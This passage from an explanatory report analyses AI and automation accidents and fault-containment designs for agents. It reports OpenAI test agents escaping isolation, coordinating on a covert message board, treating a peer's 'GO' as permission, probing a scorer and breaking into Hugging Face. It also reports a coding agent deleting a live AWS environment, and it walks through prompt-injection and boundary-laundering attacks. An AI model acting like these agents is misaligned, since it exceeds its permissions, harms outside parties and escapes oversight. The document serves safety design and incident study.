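Researchers and regulators can collect such events in incident databases and look for trends, but they can't calculate an error rate from the number of incidents alone. Suppose a database contains 40 wrong payments by AI agents one year and 120 the next. The error rate tripled if agents handled the same number of payments in both years, but fell by 70% if they handled ten times as many in the second. Outsiders seldom know how much work agents do, because most companies keep this information private. The company that gave He and colleagues its records did so anonymously, as did the teams that described their agents to Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues.

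The reports are also a biased sample. An outage that locks millions of people out of their email makes the news within minutes, while silent failures rarely reach a database. Publicity also affects the count, because after a week like the one in November, journalists look harder for AI in the next outage. Reported incidents can then rise even if the actual number does not. Fong-Jones made a related point when she said that nobody notices when things go right.

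Attributing a failure to a cause is uncertain even with a complete record. Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace failed agent runs, and its confidence in its account was high for only 38 of 95 runs. A person who classifies an incident from a news article has much less information. The November outages could appear in a database as seven AI incidents or as none, depending on the definition used.

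Even so, a single well-documented incident can prove that a particular path to failure exists, which helps a designer who had assumed it did not. Proving this requires a reconstruction of the sequence of events, which most database entries lack. Estimating how often the path leads to harm is easier inside an organisation. The payment desk knows how many letters it processed, which version of the model read each one, who approved the correction and which payments came back. If it also checks a random sample of the payments that nobody complained about, it can estimate how many errors its incident reports miss.

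## Four accidents traced step by step

The four accidents in this section involved a trading program, a self-driving test car, a coding agent and a large group of AI agents. Investigators, companies and journalists have reconstructed the order of events, but their accounts differ greatly in detail and independence, which limits what a designer can learn from some of them.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

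On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indexes fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary that times the events to the second.

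Bad news about European debt had already unsettled investors. By 2:30 p.m., orders to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

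Volume was a poor guide to how many buyers were left. Much of it came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very fast and rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts. Suppose investors buy 10,000 contracts in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders trade each of those contracts twice more, the volume rises to 30,000 and the program sells 2,700, although no new investor wants to buy.

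After 2:41, the fast traders, who had probably bought the first batches, sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and the price fell by about 3% in four minutes. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the fast traders traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more. The price fell another 1.7% in those 15 seconds.

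At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-Mini market, stopped trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat, and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it must have sold roughly 40,000 afterwards, while prices were rising. The market could absorb the sale once enough buyers had returned. This makes it more plausible that the pause helped, though we can't know what would have happened without it.

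The pause did not protect individual shares. Many firms had programmed their trading systems to stop after a sharp price move so that staff could check for faulty data and work out how much money was at risk. This was sensible for each firm, but when many stopped at once, their offers to buy disappeared. Some firms went back to trading by hand and could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold. The remaining orders to sell met stub quotes, which are placeholder prices that dealers post far from the real price because they are required to quote one. Some trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3:00, and the exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades.

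The fund company could have avoided its part in the crash by choosing a different program. In an earlier sale of similar size, it had combined manual orders with programs that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with 20 minutes this time. The existing circuit breakers, which halt the whole stock market after a large fall, did not trigger. Regulators later began testing a rule that stops trading in a single share for five minutes if its price has moved by 10% in the previous five.

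People still disagree about how much of the crash one sale caused. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and those who wanted to increase them bought about 50,000. Without the fund's 35,000, buying would have roughly matched selling, so the sale looks decisive if other investors would have traded the same way without it. They might not have, and they did more than half of the selling. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said after four days of analysis that its markets had functioned properly and that no trading it found there had contributed to the fall in share prices. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Other explanations include deliberate manipulation.

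### The death of a pedestrian in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a sequence of events that lasted about six seconds.

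The car was driving itself along a fixed route at 45 mph. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. About six seconds before the impact, she looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly predicted her path.

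Self-driving software must classify an object to predict where it will go, since a car will probably follow its lane and a pedestrian may cross the lane. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The woman was crossing about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent and that it could not avoid it within its braking limits. Uber had designed the software to rely on the operator, rather than brake, when emergency braking could only make a crash less severe. The operator looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

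By a rough calculation, hard braking at 7 metres per second squared for the full 1.2 seconds would have slowed the car by about 19 mph. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the actual reduction would have been smaller, but the pedestrian would have had a better chance. A person who has to look up and understand the scene can do little in 1.2 seconds. The NTSB found that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But she would have had to see the pedestrian well before the software stopped attempting to avoid a collision.

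Uber had also removed two backups. The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. A camera inside the car recorded the operator, who looked away for long periods throughout the 19-minute trip. Uber could have reviewed such recordings to check whether its operators were watching the road, but it rarely did.

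Nothing stopped this accident before it caused harm. Afterwards, Uber made the Volvo's warning and braking systems available during tests, put a second person back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. The city of Tempe removed a decorative brick path in the middle of the road, which had looked like a walkway despite the no-crossing signs beside it.

The facts are less disputed than how much weight each deserves. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's impaired crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency also called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If the effect is typical, Uber should have expected it. An analyst who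 starts from the design of the whole system, as Leveson does, could reasonably rank the company's failures above the operator's.

### The AWS interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, stopped working in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes. According to Reuters' summary of that report, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (the software, settings and computing resources that a service runs on), which led to a 13-hour interruption. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people.

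Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed misconfigured access controls. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company called the event "user error" and said it affected one service in one of its 39 regions. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon accepted that AI tools were involved but told reporters that this was "a coincidence" and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

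Several safeguards could have prevented the interruption. According to a reposted copy of the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who used them. Changes normally required a second person's approval, but these engineers' changes did not. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

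The newspaper's sources emphasized the agent's choice. If they are right, narrower permissions may not be enough. An engineer may legitimately need to delete environments, and an agent acting under that engineer's identity can then delete them too. A designer would need to restrict the action itself, for example by having the software block the deletion of a live environment until a second person has confirmed it and the software has verified a recent backup.

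Amazon says a badly written script could have done the same damage, and that the mistake was giving the engineer's role too many permissions. If so, the designer should give each person and tool only the permissions the task requires, and regularly check for roles that have more. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, makes sense under both accounts. Both can be true, because an agent can make a bad choice and also have more permissions than it should.

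It is still unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. One of the newspaper's sources said that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which seems inconsistent with a tool that asks before it acts. Somebody may have switched off the approval requests, or the agent may have asked and the engineer approved a deletion described as a repair. In the second case, the confirmation step gave the engineer too little information. Amazon has kept its internal report private, so outsiders can't check either explanation or find out why the interruption lasted 13 hours.

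They also cannot test the claim of coincidence. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That statement would be more convincing with figures, such as the number of harmful deletions per 10,000 changes for agents and for engineers with the same permissions. Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about a second incident. Amazon first said that the incident had not affected a customer-facing service, and later called the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

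The damage was small. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*. The same broad permissions, with no second approval, could do much more harm in a payment system.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

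The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared internal service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using this improvised message board and finds forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the hacking test, and the on-call advice is that stopping the test is not required |
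| 4–5 July | Agent activity makes the shared service crash; staff find that agents have taken control of it and shut it down |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests; agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data are affected |
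| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compare findings and connect the agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research studied how the agents worked together. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

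Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An agent stuck on one of them posted a request for help, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined. Another agent with the same task then became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. Removing the coordinator would probably have slowed the group down, but other agents sent about nine-tenths of the assignments.

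A false assumption kept the project going. Within hours the group had found a way to produce answers that would have passed the test, but the agents assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. They spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI had never installed, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. The agents had drawn the assumption from a published paper about the test, and newcomers picked it up from the message board. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, by contrast, researchers planted the false claim.

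Agents also received false permission through the board. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part, but their refusals did not stop the others. A few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

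OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene before the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. The leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not recognize the significance of the late-May observations. The people who investigated the alert on 27 June correctly identified its source and the message board, but the test continued. After the crash in July, staff rebuilt the shared service and happened to erase the board in the process. They treated the service as the problem, then restarted tests with the same kind of agents that had taken control of it.

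OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to recognise the agents as its own. Hugging Face could see an intruder but did not know who was behind it, while OpenAI had the agents' records but had not linked them to the attack. When the companies were in touch on 17 July, OpenAI was asking questions as a possible victim. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and reported them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this exchange his favourite detail.

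OpenAI writes that the alert of 19 July came from separate activity against its own infrastructure, not from the attack itself. If the agents had left that infrastructure alone, recognizing the attack might have taken even longer.

According to OpenAI's first public statement (OpenAI, 2026), Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected the intrusion and stopped it on their systems. Many of the attacking agents' runs also ended early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, so it is hard to tell how much of the attack's decline was due to the defenders. At OpenAI, other agents continued to extend their access until 19 July. The company blocked the hacking test on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work with the model family, but it found one more version still running on 29 July.

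The agents' aim is still disputed. OpenAI's first statement described a search for test solutions, and its August account still calls looking up solutions a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues give more weight to the scorer. If OpenAI is right, keeping the answers out of reach would remove much of the motive, whereas on Wijk and colleagues' account the agents would have gone looking anyway. Fortune (2026) reports a third view, from Hugging Face's post-mortem. Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously as it explored what it could do.

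The outside investigation cannot establish why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and excluded the company's own response, so that part of the history depends on OpenAI's reports. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although the researchers say they noted any removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected to these terms and asked for the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has. METR itself has since called for deeper independent investigations of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

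### Time, feedback and the authority to stop

The four accidents allowed very different amounts of time for someone to intervene.

| Accident | Time available | Missing information | Who or what could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 crash | 13 minutes from the start of the sale to the pause | Whether real buyers remained | The fund company; the exchange's automatic pause |
| Tempe | 5.6 seconds from first detection | Where the pedestrian was going | The operator, once the software could not avoid the crash |
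| AWS | Not public | Possibly, what the agent was about to delete | The engineer, with no second approval |
| Hugging Face | Two weeks from the June alert to the attack | That the agents were working together, and later whose they were | OpenAI's staff; Hugging Face on its own systems only |

Tight coupling explains a great deal about Tempe and the 2010 crash, where people had only seconds or minutes to act, but much less about Hugging Face. The agents acted quickly once inside, but someone at OpenAI could have ended the tests during the two weeks after the June alert. Slack between events helps only if someone has the relevant information and is willing to use it. For example, holding a payment until five o'clock achieves little if the colleague who notices something odd at three doesn't know whom to tell.

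The missing information was often available somewhere else. Uber had videos of its operators, one OpenAI team had seen the message board, and the exchange's computers recorded how few buy orders were left. The fund's program received feedback on trading volume every minute, but volume measured activity, and the program needed a measure of demand. A bank could make a similar mistake by judging its agents on how many cases they close, since that number also rises when they close the same case twice.

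The exchange's safeguard acted automatically, whereas OpenAI's staff in June needed a reason to interrupt a test. OpenAI has since reversed that default for its most severe alerts. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The new rule would have stopped the June run only if that alert had counted among the most severe. It could also fail if staff assume an alert is a false positive because they know what caused it. In June they knew exactly where the activity came from, which may have made it look less alarming.

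Stopping also does more harm in some systems than in others. OpenAI can pause a test without anyone outside the company losing a service, but when trading firms pause, they take away buyers everyone else relies on, which made the 2010 crash worse in individual shares. A self-driving car that brakes hard at every uncertain object will cause other accidents. Designers therefore need to know what depends on a component before they let it stop itself.

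### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable than it was once the outcome is known, and it can affect how people judge the response to the alert of 27 June. Suppose a security team gets 300 similar alerts a year, and one of them precedes a serious intrusion. A team that lets every test continue will be right 299 times, but after the intrusion its one mistake will look obvious. To judge the decision fairly, an investigator has to ask whether that alert looked different from the others on the day. There is some reason to think it did, since staff had found supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages. A fairer check would be to show experienced staff at another company all the alerts from that month, without the outcomes, and ask which tests they would stop.

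Claims that a new safeguard would have prevented an old accident have a similar problem. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, as Fortune reported in 2019. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both companies had studied their own accidents closely before making these claims. OpenAI also says it used hindsight from the investigation to make the monitor in its retrospective review better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, a good result on the same incident is weak evidence that the system would catch the next one.

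Such claims also leave out false alarms. Suppose OpenAI runs 20,000 agents a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. Staff would get 20 false alarms a day, with 30 minutes to resolve each, and might soon start clearing them without much thought. The monitor would still have caught the July agents in a replay. A proper evaluation would require OpenAI to report how often the monitor raises false alarms and how well it detects kinds of misbehaviour its developers did not anticipate.

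Choosing dramatic cases creates a separate bias. If an OpenAI employee stops a suspicious test in its first hour, nobody writes a 91-page report about it, so these four accidents can't show that people usually miss their chance to intervene.

Such cases can also make ordinary conditions look like causes. The Tempe operator had looked away for long periods throughout the trip, for 19 minutes without a crash. In the year before the 2010 crash, traders had made two other single-day sales of E-Mini contracts at least as large. Distraction and a large sale may have been necessary for these accidents, but neither was enough on its own.

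The exchange's five-second pause in trading seems to have worked, since prices recovered afterwards, but one recovery doesn't show that such pauses usually help. To find out, researchers would have to compare every time the safeguard stopped trading with similar falls in which it didn't.

The bank can collect this kind of evidence before it has an accident. Each time someone at the payment desk sees a warning, including the many times when nothing is wrong, the software could record what was on the screen, who decided what to do, and why. If a payment later goes astray, an investigator can compare the warning that mattered with the ones that looked like it.

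## Designs that stop a fault from spreading

A component with little power can do little damage when it goes wrong. An AI agent that can read letters but not send money may still misread an account number or follow a thief's hidden instructions. However, no money moves until someone else acts on the result. To contain faults, designers therefore usually consider what each component can do before they ask how often it will be wrong.

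### Limited permissions and separated environments

Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program has only the permissions their task requires. For an AI agent, software outside the model has to enforce those limits. An instruction not to delete files is only text the model processes, and other text may override it. If the agent's account has no permission to delete files, any attempt to delete them fails, whatever the model writes.

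*Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on limiting permissions as agents delegate work to one another, tests the enforcement of those limits separately from the model. It uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, chat and travel tasks while some of the text they read contains attacks. The researchers inserted the attacker's command directly, as if the model had already obeyed, so that only the permission layer could stop the command. In a separate test, the protection lowered task success by 8.6 percentage points.

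Permissions cannot prevent the misuse of a power that the task needs. The payment desk's proposing agent must be able to propose account numbers, so it can also propose wrong ones. Permissions also tend to grow, because a refused request annoys somebody immediately and leads to a wider permission, while an unnecessary permission causes no trouble until there is an accident. In the AWS interruption, the coding agent had all the permissions of the engineers who used it.

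Separated environments limit damage in a similar way. The bank could run its reading agent on a machine with no connection to the internet or the payment system, so that a hijacked agent has nowhere to send a customer's data. The usual weakness is a forgotten connection, like the internal service through which OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages. Separation also takes away information. Without access to payment records, an agent can't notice that the customer has never paid this account before, though a read-only copy would mostly solve this.

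Without an agreement with others, a bank can impose such limits only on its own agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. If the bank's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, the bank can restrict what its own agent may promise, but it needs a contract or a shared standard to restrict the supplier's agent.

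### Checks before a result moves on

A check between two components can stop a wrong result even when the first component was authorized to produce it. The errors it can catch depend on what it compares the result with. Xie and colleagues' claim-tracking layer consulted a knowledge base, but the payment desk has no comparable one.

The desk does have a partial reference. The bank's ordinary software may have stopped the payment because the name and account number did not match, and it can repeat that comparison with the corrected number. It must take the name from the original payment order, since a thief who controls the letter could supply a matching name. This check would catch a number that belongs to a stranger, but not a crossed-out number that belongs to the right firm's old account.

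Another kind of check ensures that the action carried out is the one that was approved. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an invoice and sends it to a manager. A trusted program, the gateway, stores the invoice and gives the agent only a reference number and a short summary. The agent proposes an email that contains the reference. The gateway puts the complete request, including the recipient and the version of the invoice, into a fixed form, and a policy program approves exactly that request. An executor, the only component able to send email, then checks that the approval matches the request, is recent and has not been used. If the agent changes the recipient after the approval, the executor refuses to send the email.

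Ma and Schmid tested this design on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini. Attacks succeeded in 31.5% of 629 cases without protection and in 0.6% with it. The share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 70% to 61%.

The design does not ensure that an approved request is correct. If a clerk approves the crossed-out number, the request will pass every check and the executor will send the money there. Ma and Schmid also say their guarantees fail if an attacker takes over the gateway or the executor, or if the agent can reach the email service by another route.

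### Rate limits and circuit breakers

A rate limit caps how much a component can do in a given time. Suppose the payment desk handles 75 corrections an hour, a bad update makes 10% of them wrong, and nobody notices for four hours. Without other checks, the desk sends 30 wrong payments. With a limit of 25 corrections an hour it sends 10, but two-thirds of the work is also delayed on every normal day. The bank would do better to limit only payments to accounts new to the customer, which carry most of the risk. A limit on the number of payments won't stop a thief who needs only one large payment, so the limit should cover amounts as well.

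A circuit breaker stops work when something measurable goes wrong. In ordinary software, it counts failed requests to a service. When the count reaches a threshold, it rejects all requests for a while, then lets a few through as a test and resumes normal operation if they succeed. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for AI agents, adapts the idea to keep agents from wasting tokens on a failing model provider. The trading pause of 2010 applied the same idea to a whole market.

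A silent failure produces no error messages, so a breaker that counts them will miss it. The bank needs another signal, such as mismatches between the clerk's number and the agent's, which the typing rule reveals. Suppose mismatches normally occur in 1% of cases, and the breaker withdraws the agent at the fifth mismatch in a batch of 100. With 30 batches a week, chance alone will trip the breaker about once every nine weeks. If a bad update raises the rate to 10%, the fifth mismatch will come after about 50 cases on average, or 40 minutes. A threshold of three would trip the breaker sooner, but chance alone would also trip it about twice a week.

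Groups of agents that exchange many messages may need a different trigger. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates, after each round, how much one agent's activity helps predict another's through messages, shared memory, tools and program execution. The monitor raises an early warning when total influence grows and a second pattern of influence catches up with the dominant one. It declares a cascade only if there are further signs, such as a route through the group with no weak link. It then identifies the agent where the abnormal influence began, so a breaker could isolate that agent and leave the rest running.

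Venkatesh and colleagues report that the monitor detects faults earlier and more accurately than tools that inspect the text of messages, and adds less than 1% to the delay. But it measures how strongly agents affect one another, so it may miss a wrong account number, which passes through the payment desk in the same way as a right one. It therefore suits a large group that works in rounds, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, better than a short chain.

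Circuit breakers can also do harm, as the trading firms' own pauses did in 2010. A tripped breaker at the payment desk sends every case to the clerks at once, so its value depends on whether they can handle the urgent ones.

### A simple controller that overrides a complex one

Some controllers are too complex for anyone to prove safe. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture so that such controllers could still be used. The complex controller normally runs the system. Engineers add a simple controller that they can verify and a switch that selects which of the two runs the system.

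Engineers first calculate the recoverable region, which is the set of conditions from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. At each step, the switch checks whether the system will remain in that region until the next step. If not, the simple controller takes over.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the switch checks ten times a second, the car travels another 2 metres between checks. The complex controller can therefore keep driving while the road is clear for at least 42 metres, plus an allowance for acceleration and brake response time. If the clear distance is shorter, the simple controller takes over and brakes.

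This design is attractive for AI because engineers have to verify only the simple controller and the switch. The complex controller can be a neural network with unknown faults, as long as the switch can always take control away from it in time. Sha cited a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used the older, well-tested control laws of the 747.

The guarantee holds only if the sensors work and the engineers have calculated the recoverable region correctly. A car that does not detect an obstacle will not brake for it, whichever controller is in charge. If the engineers assume dry roads, 42 metres will not be enough in the rain. If they draw the region very cautiously, the simple controller will keep taking over and the complex one will add little. In Tempe, the Volvo's own automatic braking could have acted as a simple override, though without a proof like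 Simplex's. It was off while Uber's system was driving.

The idea is harder to apply to the payment desk because no formula can check whether an account number is the one the customer meant, but the bank can define the recoverable region by what it can still undo. Until the money leaves, a short program can hold any payment that breaks a few fixed rules, such as a daily limit on the total sent to new accounts. A held payment can miss its due date, so the program also needs to set a deadline for a clerk to decide whether to release it.

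### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Prompt injection calls for an extra kind of separation, since one letter may contain both the information an agent needs and instructions it must not follow. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker may fool the model. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the rest of the system must therefore make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action, and they describe six designs for doing this.

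| Design | How it limits the agent | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Ask for an unsuitable action on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its steps before it reads any outside text | Change the content of a planned step, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get one document wrongly classified |
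| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads the untrusted text | Change a value that the planning model passes on unseen |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query itself |

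All six designs give up some flexibility. For example, an agent that plans before it reads a document cannot revise its plan when the document contains a good reason to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend agents that can do less.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. It builds on a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model receives the user's request and plans the work, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. It stores its answers under labels, and the privileged model can refer to a label without reading the answer.

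*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a gap that DeepMind's researchers found in Willison's own design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes cannot add a step to the plan, but can get the quarantined model to return a different address. The assistant then carries out the correct plan and sends the document to the attacker.

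CaMeL closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. At the payment desk, it would work like this:

1. The privileged model receives the bank's instruction to find the corrected account number in a letter and pay the customer's supplier. It has not seen the letter.
2. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the letter, asks the quarantined model for the account number, and calls the payment tool.
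3. A special interpreter runs the program. It tags the letter as untrusted, and gives the same tag to the account number because the number came from the letter.
4. Before each call to a tool, the interpreter applies the bank's rules to the tags. A rule might allow anyone to fetch a letter but allow a payment only if the account number comes from a trusted source.
5. If the rule forbids the payment, the interpreter blocks it or asks a person to approve it.

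The tags are what the name calls capabilities. They record the source of a value and who may read it.

### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL's central guarantee is control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can take only the steps in a plan made from trusted information. Hidden text in a letter cannot add a step that emails the customer's file to a stranger, even if it completely fools the quarantined model, because that model has no tools. Willison values CaMeL because it does not depend on recognising attacks. With a filter that catches 99% of attacks, an attacker can still look for the 1% it misses.

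Untrusted text can still affect which of the planned steps the program takes. For example, if the program shortens the hold for urgent letters, a thief can get a shorter hold by writing "urgent" in the letter.

The guarantee also doesn't cover whether a value is correct, so the bank has to write rules for that. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the obvious rule for payments, which forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted text. At the payment desk, this rule would block every correction, since the new account number always comes from a letter. The desk needs a trusted route for the number, such as a clerk who types it from the picture of the letter.

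CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because its rules are strict. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with no attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. CaMeL completed 49 tasks, including only 6 of the 16 banking tasks. They also ran their own extension of CaMeL, which checks the plan in advance. Both systems blocked the plan in 17 of the 97 tasks, and in another 22 the plan did not do what the user wanted. A stronger planning model would probably reduce the second number, but the rules would still be as strict.

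The design leaves other gaps. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, point out that CaMeL trusts the user's own request, so an employee who pastes part of a letter into the request defeats the separation. CaMeL also does not inspect the final text it shows people. A summary may therefore repeat a document's instruction to forward a file to an outside address, and a clerk may follow it. Information can also leak indirectly. For example, if a secret number determines how many times a program visits a website, anyone who counts the visits learns the number.

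CaMeL's developers acknowledge, in a passage Willison quotes, that somebody has to write and update the rules, and that users who see too many approval requests start to approve everything. CaMeL would also do nothing about the crossed-out number, because an honest misreading is not an attack and breaks no rule about where data came from.

Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL to handle rules about the order of events, such as a rule that every case the agents open must end with a payment, a rejection or a handoff to a clerk. CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it has no natural way to require that something happen later. The extension maps every path the program could take and checks the map before anything runs. In one test, it caught seven unsafe variants of a plan for handling security alerts, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose most of the rules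 because CaMeL could not express them, so the result shows which rules each system can express, not how often real plans go wrong.

### When protected agents call one another

Reid and colleagues (2025) warned that a group of agents is not necessarily safe even if each agent is. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) give an example. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. They had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

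The database agent and the coordinating agent both kept to their plans, as CaMeL guarantees. But the coordinating agent put the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to a third agent, which sends messages and treats the coordinator's requests as trusted. The third agent's privileged model read the instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

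They also prove that any hierarchy of agents has this weakness if any of its tools returns untrusted data and the agents are flexible enough to pass results on in their requests. Some user request will then let that data influence another agent's plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy splits each request into an instruction and a set of data values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data values keep their tags when they move to the next agent. The researchers tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each.

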